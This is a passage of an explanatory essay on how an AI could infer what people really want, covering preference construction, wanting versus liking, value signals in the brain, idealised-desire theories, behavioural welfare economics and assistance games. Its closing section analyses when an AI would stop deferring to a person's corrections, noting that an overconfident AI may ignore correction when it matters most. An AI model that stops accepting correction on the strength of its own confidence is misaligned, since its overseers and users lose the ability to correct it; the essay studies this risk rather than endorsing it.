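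Asking people about their wants can also change them. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) misled people about the political opinions they had just given, and found that the false beliefs and the justifications people invented could have a lasting effect on their attitudes. In *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, the changes persisted about a week later and were largest among people who were allowed to justify the false answers at length. An assistant that summarises its user's goals slightly wrongly and invites the user to elaborate might lead the user to adopt the goals it describes. Letting users correct the summary, as Sapkota and colleagues did, helps only if the users notice the error.

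### Preferences made up on the spot

Sometimes people may have no settled preference to report. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, describe a proposal by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic that people construct a preference when someone asks for it. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed this because different ways of measuring the same preference give conflicting results. For instance, someone may put a higher price on one of two gambles but pick the other when asked to choose between them.

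Citing the psychologist Nick Chater, Hayden and Niv suggest that when two things would meet a person's needs about equally well, the person may choose at random, follow a rule of thumb or repeat an earlier choice. The person in the kitchen might have picked the crisps on the first evening for no particular reason and then mostly repeated that choice. If so, a model that assigned the person a strong want for crisps would be wrong, because the repeated choices came from habit rather than preference.

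Choosing something might also make people like it more, but *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose* argues that researchers may have greatly overestimated this effect. In one experiment, people chose between items they couldn't see, so existing preferences couldn't guide them. Their ratings then shifted towards what they had chosen by only about 0.07. In related experiments with visible items, the shift was 0.38. But ratings shifted by 0.11 towards the chosen items even when people chose after giving both sets of ratings, so the choice couldn't have caused that shift. Much of the change probably comes from people reconsidering the items before they choose.

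Many preferences are also too strong for improvisation to matter much. Few people need to work out exact values for an orange and a car to know which would help them get across town. In the experiments by Grassi and colleagues, people were more likely to object to a swap when they had been confident in their original choice, and one person who let a swap pass described the choice as "a 50:50 decision". This suggests that people improvise mainly when they have little preference either way. *Does choice change preferences?* describes work by economists on "preference discovery", which makes the stronger assumption that people have true tastes but learn them, incompletely, by trying things.

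Hayden and Niv also suggest that preferences may be stable because the process of constructing an answer strongly tends toward the same result each time. It is hard to see how this differs from having the preference. Someone who would choose tea however and whenever they were asked has a stable disposition to choose tea, and on action-based theories of desire that is most of what it means to want tea. The idea that people construct preferences is more troubling when the answer depends on how someone asks. The office workers in Amsterdam gave one answer a week ahead and another on the day, and neither way of asking obviously reveals what they wanted.

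### Wanting without liking

Researchers who studied the brain found that wanting something and enjoying it depend on different brain processes, which choices alone would not have revealed. In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes how Kent Berridge and colleagues came to doubt this. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as babies do, so an experimenter can judge whether a rat likes a taste without waiting for it to choose anything.

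Berridge's team destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in parts of rats' brains important for reward. The rats never again ate or drank on their own. Yet the rats licked their lips as much as normal rats when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths, and they could still learn to dislike a sweet taste. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without showing any more enjoyment of it.

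The results in people are similar. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people want rewards but not how much they like them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, whose brains lack dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings even when they are apathetic about getting one. This is strong evidence against Carolyn Morillo's view that pleasure is the activity of the dopamine system.

Robinson and Berridge use "wanting", in quotation marks, to mean a pull towards a reward that is produced by dopamine. This pull is strongest when something reminds the person of the reward, and it can act without the person knowing. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They said that both buttons delivered a placebo and often insisted that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. An observer could have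 detected the attraction by counting the presses, but not by relying on what the users said.

Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that repeated drug use makes the dopamine systems of vulnerable people react more strongly to reminders of the drug, and that this can last for years. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* restates the theory's main consequence, that "wanting" can grow while the pleasure stays the same or falls. Other researchers put more weight on the distress of withdrawal, habit or weak self-control. Robinson and Berridge accept that all of these play a part, but they point out that people relapse long after withdrawal has ended, and that finding drugs often takes more ingenuity than habit can explain.

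If this theory is right, the anatomy and chemistry in Steiner's heroin example explain a want, though an unusually persistent one. The theory also supports the realist's reply that heroin changes the agent and not just the surroundings, because on this theory the drug changes how the person's brain responds to the same reminders.

A more extreme experiment separates wanting from any plausible benefit. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, put rats in a chamber with a metal rod that gave them an electric shock when they touched it. Ordinary rats soon learned to avoid it. In a second group, a laser stimulated cells in part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in motivation, whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod. These rats kept returning to the rod, and even climbed over a barrier to reach it. They received about 14 shocks a day, while the ordinary rats received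 fewer than two. When the researchers turned off the laser, the rats largely lost interest in the rod.

Some of these rats wouldn't work for the laser alone, so the laser probably didn't simply give them pleasure that made up for the shocks. An earlier study, *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, describes similar results as perhaps the strongest demonstration so far that "wanting" can occur with no "liking" at all. It also found that a dummy rod that gave no shocks did not become attractive, so the shocks mattered. But even the experimenters, who had produced the want, couldn't easily tell whether the rats wanted the shocks or only the rod.

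Suppose the sight of the packet makes the person in the kitchen crave crisps, but they barely enjoy eating them. The want is real, but it is a poor reason to order more. The person could reasonably ask an assistant to keep the packet out of sight, because the craving depends on reminders. Similarly, flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette until a long flight is nearly over and they can soon have one.

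Sotala (2016) argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that an AI should look for people's values in the way their brains assign value to situations. Sotala concentrates on liking, because things that people want without liking seem closer to compulsions, but calls this only a preliminary conjecture. Focusing on liking handles the craving well, since it can show that the craving promises little enjoyment, but an AI that followed this approach strictly would leave out a great deal. Someone may care very much about sitting with a dying parent and enjoy none of it, so liking doesn't measure how much something matters to a person.

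Evidence of liking can still correct a mistaken reading of behaviour. In a test that Sotala describes, experimenters show young children a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and tell them they will get the one they *don't* point at. Three-year-olds often understand this and point at the five treats anyway. An observer who knew only the rule and the choice would conclude that the children wanted two treats. But the children would presumably look disappointed when they got the two treats, which would suggest that they had wanted the five.

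### The search for a value signal

If the brain recorded how much a person wanted each option, an observer could read off the person's reward function instead of inferring it. Many neuroeconomists, who study how brains make choices, think the brain does something like this by placing every option on a single scale of value, a "common currency" that lets people compare crisps with money or an hour's sleep. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) defends this view. Activity in two brain regions, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, rises with the expected value of options such as food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes. This activity also helps predict how people trade these off against each other. Sripada adds that without a common scale, a brain would need a separate rule for every trade-off between goods, and would have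 to revise those rules whenever the goods changed.

Hayden and Niv reply that a signal can rise and fall with value without representing it. People pay more attention to things they want and act more vigorously to get them, so a signal for attention or vigour would look much the same as one for value. A cell might also respond to which option is present rather than how good it is. Most cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, the area researchers most often associate with value, show no relation to value. Of the rest, some respond more strongly to better options and some to worse ones.

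A small calculation shows how such a pattern could arise by chance. Suppose each cell responds at a different rate to each of three drinks, for reasons that have nothing to do with how much the animal likes them. The three rates can come in six orders. In one of these the rate rises with the animal's preferences, and in another it falls, so

$$\frac{2}{3!} = \frac{1}{3}$$

of the cells would appear to track value. With six drinks, the share would be only 2 in 720. Hayden and Niv suggest a more direct test. If cells represent value on a common scale, they should respond to two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice much as they respond to one picture that promises 0.2 ml. When they wrote, they knew of no experiment that had tried this with new combinations.

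They also give an example of a system that chooses well although nothing in it works out an overall value. About 20 features matter when honeybees choose a new nest site, including size, sunlight and safety. Each scout checks only three or four of these, not very accurately, and advertises the site to other bees if it seems good enough. Scouts for different sites compete for followers until one site wins. A scientist who measured the advertising would find more of it for better sites, though no bee had assessed any site as a whole. Similarly, people who choose a flat by comparing rents, and look at the neighbourhoods only if the rents are close, may never give any flat an overall value.

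Sripada concedes that someone who uses a shortcut like this isn't choosing directly by value, but argues that people learn which shortcuts to use from the value of the results. The evidence for this is promising, though Sripada says it is not decisive. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* rejects the common scale and proposes that people can compare options only by a particular standard, which depends on their goals or current state. Crisps might then rank above the apple on taste and below it on health, with no fact about which has more value overall.

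Even if Sripada is right, a value signal may be a poor match for the reward functions that observers infer. Suppose half of employers would hire candidate A, who is very likeable, and half would hire candidate B, who works very hard. Then a third candidate, S, who is much like A, applies. In experiments of this kind, B keeps roughly the same share, while S takes about half of A's. The noisy-choice rule can't reproduce this, because it keeps the ratio of A's share to B's the same no matter who else applies.

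| | A | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two candidates | 50% | 50% | – |
| Three candidates, noisy-choice rule | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Three candidates, typical pattern | 25% | 50% | 25% |

An observer who applied the rule to the last row would conclude that employers now wanted B more than A, with *b* times the utility gap equal to ln 2, or about 0.69. Sripada explains the pattern without any change in what employers care about. Their attention moves between the candidates' qualities while they decide. When they think about hard work, B gains, and when they think about likeability, A and S share the gains. On this account, the value signal is real and explains the choice, but it isn't a fixed record of what the employer wants, because it builds up during the decision and depends on what the employer happens to be thinking about.

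### Agents whose goal is known

Artificial agents make it easier to see what inner evidence can add, because their engineers choose the goal and can read every number inside. Sotala describes a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games by trying to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers examined its internal map of situations in one of these games, Space Invaders. Situations with similar prospects of future reward lay close together even when they looked different on the screen, while those that looked alike lay further apart if their prospects differed. Anyone who watched the program play could have guessed that it was after points, but the inner evidence also showed that it kept track of how promising each situation was.

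Another successful agent might contain much less. Hayden and Niv describe a learner with two parts, which researchers have linked to parts of the human brain. A *critic* estimates how much reward to expect, and an *actor* stores a tendency to take each action. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, and the critic currently expects 2. The actor becomes more likely to repeat an action that yields 3 drops, one more than expected, and less likely to repeat the action that yields 1, one fewer than expected. Eventually the actor may take the third action every time, with stored tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. An observer who read these tendencies as values would conclude that the third action was much better than the fourth, and that one drop was as good as two.

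Sripada replies that the amounts of juice that adjusted the actor are themselves a common currency, so value did guide the agent earlier, while it was learning. That is right about how the agent learned, but it doesn't help an observer who arrives afterwards and finds only the four tendencies. If parts of the brain work like this, a scan at the moment of choice could show what someone is about to do without showing how much they want anything.

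The same agent shows why a trained goal isn't automatically a desire. Suppose the engineers stop supplying juice for the third action. If the agent is still learning, its results are now worse than expected, so it tries other actions and eventually settles on the fourth, which also produces juice. The belief-relative theory predicts this of an agent that wants juice. If the engineers have turned the learning off, the agent keeps taking the third action and gets nothing. The engineers trained both versions for the same goal, but the frozen one looks more like the person who always grabs the nearest snack. The learning-based theory presumably also implies that the frozen version has lost its desire. An observer therefore has to know how an agent works now, as well as how its makers trained it, to decide whether it wants what they trained it to get.

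With people, nobody chose the goal in advance. One result is what Hayden and Niv call the "neuroeconomic relativity problem". Suppose some cells fire exactly in line with how much a person's choices suggest they value each option. To show that the cells track value and not just the tendency to choose, an experimenter would need a case where the two differ and the cells follow value. But the experimenter can measure value only through the person's choices. Experimenters can change both people's preferences between snacks or other goods and the activity in the supposed value areas just by directing people's attention, which shouldn't change what the goods are worth to them. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer had the same trouble interpreting the variables in Alice's poker program.

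Berridge avoided the problem because he had a measure of liking that didn't depend on what the rats chose. People already accept lip-licking as a sign of enjoyment in babies, so he could ask which brain changes affected it. No comparable sign distinguishes what someone really wants from what they choose by mistake. Suppose a scanner found a true value signal in the person in the kitchen, and at nine in the evening it was higher for crisps than for the apple, which would explain why they took the crisps. A scan a week earlier, while they were ordering their snacks, might well have favoured the apple. Both readings would be accurate, and the observer would still have to decide which one an assistant should act on.

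## What a person would want with the mistakes removed

The person in the kitchen may already have a view about which scan an assistant should act on. If they say they wish the evening craving would go away, they are endorsing one of their two wants over the other. Many philosophers and economists think that a real desire is whatever a person endorses in this way, or would endorse if they knew more and reasoned better. On this view, both scans can be accurate even though only one matches what the person really wants. But the observer then has to work out what the person would want in conditions that may never occur.

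### Desires about desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from *second-order desires*, which are desires about one's own desires. He gives the example of an unwilling addict, who wants to take the drug and also wants not to. The addict wants to act on the desire to abstain, and when they take the drug anyway, they feel that something other than their own will made them do it. Frankfurt contrasts them with a "wanton", who has the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one they act on.

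An observer who only sees the two addicts take the drug can't tell them apart. But the unwilling addict may also flush the supply away or ask a friend to hide it, much as the simulated walker took a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. So second-order desires can affect behaviour, but an observer has to look beyond the final choice to detect them.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is still just a desire, so it isn't obvious why it should have more authority than the desire it is about. If it needs the backing of a third-order desire, that one will need a fourth. Frankfurt replied that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that no further question arises for them. Identifying with a desire in this way may end a person's doubts without making them right. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and reproaches himself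 for wanting to protect him. An observer who relied on Huck's endorsement would have to say that his real desire was to turn Jim in, and few readers of the novel would agree.

### What a better-informed self would want

Other philosophers ask what a person would want after correcting their mistakes. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Someone who has hated dogs since one bit them might lose the aversion after thinking often enough about how rarely dogs bite.

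Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew this and reasoned without error would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. Railton asks what this *idealised adviser* would want for the actual person, which may differ from what the adviser would want for himself. For example, an adviser with no cravings could safely keep crisps in the house for guests, but he would want the actual person not to buy any, because he knows that person would eat them.

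Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the adviser may be very different from the person being advised. The adviser might need a different temperament to appreciate every life open to a shy and cautious person, including the adventurous ones, and it is unclear why the shy person should defer to someone like that. This objection is much stronger against some corrections than others. Lonnie needs only one fact, and he would presumably ask for water as soon as he heard it. Someone who would have to read philosophy for ten years before agreeing with their adviser has less reason to think the adviser speaks for them.

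David Sobel objected in 1994 that the adviser may be unable to learn what every life is like. Knowing what a life is like may require experiencing it, and some lives depend on ignorance of the others. For instance, someone who has lived in a large city can't find out what it is like to grow up Amish and know nothing else. If the adviser samples the lives one after another, each will affect how the adviser experiences the next, so the verdict may depend on the order. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next, but would eventually have to remember them all to compare them, and the order of remembering might matter too.

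The order in which a person learns about something can affect whether they want it, even when it is a single dish. The diner who tasted escamoles before learning that they were ant larvae ended up quite liking them. Someone who learned this first might never have tried them. Both could eventually know the same facts about the dish and still disagree about whether to order it, and the idealised-desire theory doesn't determine which of them is better informed in the way that matters.

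### Subtracting error from choices

Economists pursue a practical version of the same project in *behavioural welfare economics*, where they treat some choices as mistakes and try to recover the preferences the person would have acted on without them. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes and criticises this approach. Its best-known advocates are Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who want policymakers to make people better off by those people's own standards. They count a decision as bad if the person would have chosen differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

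Some mistakes are easy to identify. When energy companies sell identical electricity at different prices, a household that picks the more expensive tariff has almost certainly made a mistake. The mistake is harder to identify in a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues. Students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Being told that you own a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

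In 2001, Han Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed a method of purification that corrects the mistakes with a formula. It is meant for professionals such as a doctor treating an unconscious patient who had earlier answered questions about hypothetical risks. The doctor estimates how far the patient's answers overweight or underweight probabilities, then recalculates using the true probabilities.

The Allais paradox shows the effect of removing mistakes. Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 in the table below, but also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, which violates the standard theory of rational choice. Suppose $2.5 million is worth 1 to someone, $500,000 is worth 0.8 and nothing is worth 0. Suppose they also treat probabilities of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.99 as if they were 0.19, 0.20 and 0.91. Gamble 2 is then worth 0.19 + (0.91 − 0.19) × 0.8 = 0.77 to them. With the true probabilities, it is worth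 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.8 = 0.81.

| Gamble | As the person weighs it | With true probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1: $500,000 for certain | **0.80** | 0.80 |
| 2: 10% chance of $2.5 million, 89% of $500,000, 1% of nothing | 0.77 | **0.81** |
| 3: 11% chance of $500,000 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 4: 10% chance of $2.5 million | **0.19** | **0.10** |

The better gamble in each pair is in bold. The formula implies that the person's first choice was the mistake and that they really prefer gamble 2. Leonard Savage, a statistician who helped create the standard theory, once made the same two choices. After rewriting the gambles as lottery tickets, he decided that his second choice was the mistake, so he kept gamble 1 and switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3. Either correction makes the choices consistent, so the inconsistency alone doesn't show which choice was wrong.

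### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues also doubt that there was an error to correct. People who face the Allais gambles have just read the probabilities and would repeat them correctly if asked. They choose *as if* they believed something false, but nobody has shown that they reason from a false belief.

More generally, Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes an *inner rational agent*. Economists who use this method picture each person as a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what the chooser sees and does. They explain the distortions psychologically but give no such explanation of the chooser. The slow, reflective part of the mind, which psychologists call System 2, is an unlikely candidate. It probably evolved as an addition to older, automatic processes, so there is little reason to expect it to have a complete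 set of preferences of its own.

To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes either cream cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe but has unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control. He knows precisely how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is better overall, he makes no mistake by following his inclination to take the one in front. Removing Joe's limitations would then leave his choice just as dependent on the display. If a rational person must always have a ranking, SuperReasoner might have to invent one, which would tell us very little about Joe.

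This seems right about cake and fruit, though it assumes that the facts do not settle the matter. It does not apply to electricity tariffs, where everyone agrees on what makes one option better.

Infante and colleagues allow economists a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. A doctor who has to choose for an unconscious patient may adjust the patient's conflicting answers to fit a usable model, just as a statistician must assign a single address to someone with two homes. The doctor would be wrong only to claim that the patient had the adjusted preferences all along.

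*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist who relies only on structural rationality doesn't have to assume that people have a rational reasoner inside them. That answers the psychological objection, but it doesn't help to choose between the formula's correction of the Allais choices and Savage's, since both produce preferences that fit together.

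### Bernheim's narrower definition of a mistake

The economist Douglas Bernheim agrees that "true preferences" are fictions. Like Lichtenstein and Slovic, he believes that people construct preferences when they need them. But he thinks an observer can identify mistakes, because a choice can be a mistake without departing from a true preference. On his account, a person making a mistake must misunderstand what the options are or what they lead to, given the information available to them, and must be disposed to choose differently when they understand.

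In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she remembers it as containing bananas. It actually contains pears, and she would have taken the red box, which contains apples, if she had looked inside both. An observer can establish all this without a theory of her deeper preferences, by asking her what she thinks is in the boxes and then opening them.

Bernheim then sets mistaken choices aside and looks for agreement among the rest. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If someone who fully understands a mug values it at $3 in one setting and $5 in another, Bernheim concludes only that it is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

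This caution leaves open which snack the person in the kitchen really wants. They know what crisps and apples are. They order the apple a week ahead and take the crisps on the night, and neither choice involves a misunderstanding, so neither snack is unambiguously better. Many economists would side with the earlier choice and call the later one a failure of self-control. Bernheim suspects that economists who always favour the long view may be successful workaholics who think everyone else should be more like them. He points out that one could just as well say that people overthink when they plan and that happiness lies in living for the moment.

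Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, accepts that the part of Bernheim's method that tolerates inconsistency doesn't rely on an inner rational agent, but he objects to how Bernheim excludes mistakes. Bernheim and two colleagues asked people to value pairs of equivalent investments, such as $10 growing at 6 per cent a day for 15 days, which comes to $23.97, and a promise of $24 in 15 days. If someone valued the two differently and failed a test on compound interest, the researchers treated the valuation of the $24 promise as the correct one. Sugden replies that a rate of return and a final sum are like two languages for describing the same investment, and neither is more correct. An ordinary saver may value an investment without first working out the payment and then discounting it, and in that case a false belief about the payment doesn't explain the valuation.

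Bernheim's defence is that the saver cares only about how much money arrives and when. This seems the better argument here, because people spend sums of money and not rates of return. One could test it by seeing whether savers would pay to have a rate converted into a final sum but not to have a final sum converted into a rate. The method can also produce results its users may not welcome. For example, a course on compound interest improved people's knowledge and raised their valuations, as expected, but it didn't make them better off overall, because they raised their valuations indiscriminately.

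Thoma (2021) also argues that Bernheim's approach survives the critique. As Sugden reports her view, a latent preference is one a person would reach by reasoning well from their current interests, without changing the fundamental ones. Sugden answers that these interests may depend on the context. The person in the kitchen may care more about their health at noon and more about enjoying the evening at nine, and perfect reasoning would then lead them to a different snack at each time.

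### Two proposals for machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies the idealised-desire theory to a powerful AI. In its simplest example, which is close to Norma's, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for box B, so a helper who knows where the diamond is should give him box B. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had developed further together and "were more the people we wished we were". The last condition brings in second-order desires. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed.

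Yudkowsky anticipated versions of both philosophical objections. He used *spread* for how unpredictable the extrapolation is, which is high for an adviser whose verdict depends on the order of information. He used *distance* for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, which is high for Rosati's stranger. Fred's case has almost no spread or distance. Both would be useful warnings for a cautious AI, but someone would still have to decide how much of either is too much. Yudkowsky also wanted people's own wishes to govern the method of extrapolation, but an AI would need some method for working out those wishes before it could consult them.

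Stuart Armstrong's *Research Agenda v0.9* (2019) stays closer to what people want now. Armstrong starts with *partial preferences*, the comparisons people make in their mental models between situations that differ in a few respects, such as "Crisps would be nicer than an apple with this film." An AI could find more of them by asking brief hypothetical questions. It would then weight them and combine them into a single utility function. *Meta-preferences*, such as a wish to be less ruled by cravings, would help set the weights. Armstrong aimed for an adequate result and didn't claim it would be the only possible one.

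A toy calculation shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose the person's evening preference for crisps has a strength of 3 and their daytime preference for the apple has a strength of 2. If *w* is the weight that the AI gives to cravings, the combined preference for crisps is

$$3w - 2$$

At full weight this is 1, so crisps win. If the person's meta-preference halves the weight, the result is −0.5 and the apple wins. The answer changes at *w* = 2/3, and the AI needs a rule for how strongly a meta-preference should count before it can determine whether the person's weight is above or below that value. This is Watson's question about Frankfurt again, and here a programmer has to answer it by choosing a number.

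Steiner thought a learned model was more promising than Armstrong's hand-designed parts. Such a model might learn from human conversation how people usually weigh a craving against a resolution, so the programmer wouldn't have to choose *w*. But the person in the kitchen may weigh them differently.

### Helping people reach their own answer

An AI could also help people to reflect, which would leave the final judgement with them. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, by Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), proposes algorithms that act as "thought partners". They borrow the term *reflective equilibrium* from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it for the point where someone's moral principles and considered judgements fit together. They use it to mean the choice a person would make after carefully processing all the information they could feasibly have at the time. This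 standard is less demanding than Railton's, in which the adviser knows everything relevant.

They write the error in a decision as

$$\varepsilon(X) = D(X) - D^*(X)$$

where *X* stands for the person and their circumstances, *D* is what they choose and *D*\* is what they would choose in reflective equilibrium. Someone who always defers to people's choices assumes that the error is about zero. Someone who nudges everybody to save more assumes that everybody errs in the same direction. A typical recommender system treats errors as noise that averages out. Ludwig and colleagues want to allow for errors that differ between people, since one worker may save too little while another is about to be evicted and saves too much.

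Their model is Save More Tomorrow, a scheme in which a consultant discussed retirement savings with employees. Of 315 employees approached, 286 wanted the help. Among those who met the consultant, 28 per cent raised their savings at once, 56 per cent arranged to do so at their next pay rise, and 16 per cent decided against an increase. An algorithm could offer similar conversations to far more people. It could also explain confusing documents and point out common errors, such as putting more money into a failing investment because of what has already been spent.

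It is hard to know when someone has reached equilibrium. Ludwig and colleagues suggest giving a random sample of users more information and different framings of the decision. If their choices stay the same, they are probably closer to equilibrium. They admit the test is imperfect. It would detect a confused choice of credit card quite well. But a stubborn person would pass it even without thinking about the choice, and someone torn between crisps and an apple would fail it without settling on either as their considered choice. Reflection can also change what it is supposed to reveal, as when people adopted political opinions after explaining answers they had never given.

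### Whose idea of the true self?

People often express such judgements by saying what someone wants "deep down". The Practical Ethics blog discusses the philosopher Joshua Knobe's example of Mark Pierpont, a Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong and is attracted to men. By Frankfurt's standard, Pierpont's religious convictions seem to represent what he really wants, because he endorses them and rejects the attraction. Many people would say instead that his convictions are stopping him from being himself. Knobe suspected that each side was relying on its own view of which life is worth living.

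In the first study in Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), about 130 participants read about people whose behaviour had changed and judged whether the new behaviour reflected the person's true self or something more superficial. Some changes were morally good, such as becoming a caring father, and others were bad or neutral. Participants were more likely to attribute the good changes to the true self. In the second study, about 200 people who identified as liberal or conservative read about changes towards liberal or conservative values. Each group tended to attribute the changes that matched its own values to the true self.

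*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated both studies with 803 Americans. The figures below are partial eta squared values, roughly the share of the variation in answers that an effect accounts for once other effects are set aside.

| Effect on true-self judgements | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad change, choosing between true and surface self | 39% | 20% |
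| Good or bad change, rating on a scale | 33% | 22% |
| Match between the change and the observer's politics | 4% | 35% |

In Lee and Feldman's study, the first effect was smaller but still large, and the political effect, which had been weak, was much stronger. Part of the increase may come from changes to the method, since Lee and Feldman used a different rating scale and let people identify as independent instead of making them pick a side. Still, the results are good evidence that observers' values affect what they consider to be someone's true self.

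When liberals and conservatives read the same description of a stranger whose politics change, they disagree about whether the stranger's true self has emerged, and they can't both be right. Observers who see goodness deep inside everyone could still be right in principle. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) argue that this habit of seeing goodness also explains why people's moral views affect their judgements about what someone values and whether someone has shown weakness of will. An observer makes both kinds of judgement in deciding that the crisps were a lapse.

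Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people agree about each other's wants because they share normative assumptions. If so, these studies suggest that the agreement depends partly on shared values and will fail where values differ. A doctor may be confident that the person in the kitchen really wants to eat better, while a friend who thinks life is too short for diets may be equally confident that the person really wants the crisps.

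Anyone who claims to have found a real desire should therefore be able to name the mistake they removed and explain why it counts as one. They can check their conclusion by asking whether someone who disapproved of the desire would reach it too. Norma's boxes pass this check easily, because a person who hates apples would still agree that she wanted the red one. Judging their own case doesn't solve the problem for the person in the kitchen, because people also tend to think of their own true selves as good. When they say that their real self is the one who orders the apple, they may be telling the observer which of their wants they admire.

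## Whether a model of behaviour is enough to guide an AI

An AI that shops for the person in the kitchen has to buy something, whichever of their wants the person admires. A model of the person's wants can guide the AI well as long as it leads to purchases that the person is content with or can easily return, even if it doesn't describe a real desire.

### Helping people with imperfect models

People help one another on this basis all the time. Someone who shops for their partner has a rough idea of what the partner likes, gets most of it right, and hears about the mistakes afterwards. This works partly because the mistakes do little harm and the partner can complain, and partly because the two mostly agree about what counts as a mistake.

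Route planning provides the best large-scale evidence that an AI can do something similar. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Google researchers report a 16 to 24 per cent improvement in "route quality", meaning how often the recommended route matched, road for road, the one the driver had taken. They compared their method with a planner that looked for the fastest route, with hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, the share of exact matches for driving rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of about 16 per cent. For mopeds and scooters in a smaller test region, it rose from 44.8 to 55.6 per cent, a gain of about 24 per cent.

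The study measured how well the model reproduced drivers' routes, not how satisfied the drivers were. All the trips came from people who had navigation switched on, and some of them were probably following the directions. A match between the model's route and the driver's may therefore partly reflect what an earlier version of the app recommended.

Some of the inferred wants are also plainly false. In Nottingham, the map marked one stretch of road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers went through it, and the model fitted their behaviour by attaching a large positive reward to that stretch. The reward compensates for the error in the map, but read as a want, it would falsely imply that drivers love going through the gate. Similarly, attributing a taste for wasabi to Sam would compensate for an observer's ignorance of what Sam believed. The recommended routes improve anyway,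 but if someone locked the gate, the model would keep sending drivers towards it. Nearly all of its 360 million parameters are separate rewards for individual pieces of road, and these give no information about a road that doesn't exist yet.

The model can be wrong about such things and still be useful because the driver types in the destination, so the model only has to infer how people like to get there. An AI choosing snacks has no such destination to work from. The researchers removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long, based on a sensible normative assumption about what doesn't count as a preference.

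### Leaving room for correction

An AI that might be wrong about what someone wants can let them correct it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues developed this idea in 2016 as *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, now usually called an *assistance game*. The AI tries to maximise the person's reward function without knowing it. It starts with a range of possible reward functions and narrows the range using what the person does and says. An objection counts as evidence about the reward, so the AI has a reason to listen to it.

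Suppose the AI is considering an order of crisps. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the order would be worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it would be worth −10. Placing the order without asking has an expected value of

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$$

If the AI asks first, and the person approves the order only when it is good for them, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Asking is better because the person stops the bad orders.

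People also make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the order is good or bad, asking is worth

$$0.6(1-e) \times 10 - 0.4e \times 10 = 6 - 10e$$

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the AI does better by deferring to a person only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. If the AI has a 0.4 chance of being wrong, deferring is better only when the person's error rate, *e*, is below 0.4. An AI that is 95 per cent sure should stop asking anyone who errs more than one time in 20.

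That is reasonable if the AI's confidence is justified. But if its designers left the person's real reward function out of the possibilities it considers, the AI may become very confident in the best of the wrong ones and stop deferring when the person most needs to correct it. Someone also has to decide which of the person's answers are mistakes. If the person cancels the apples at nine in the evening and asks for crisps, the AI can treat this as a correction or as a lapse. The planner-reward theorem implies that the person's behaviour can't show which it is.

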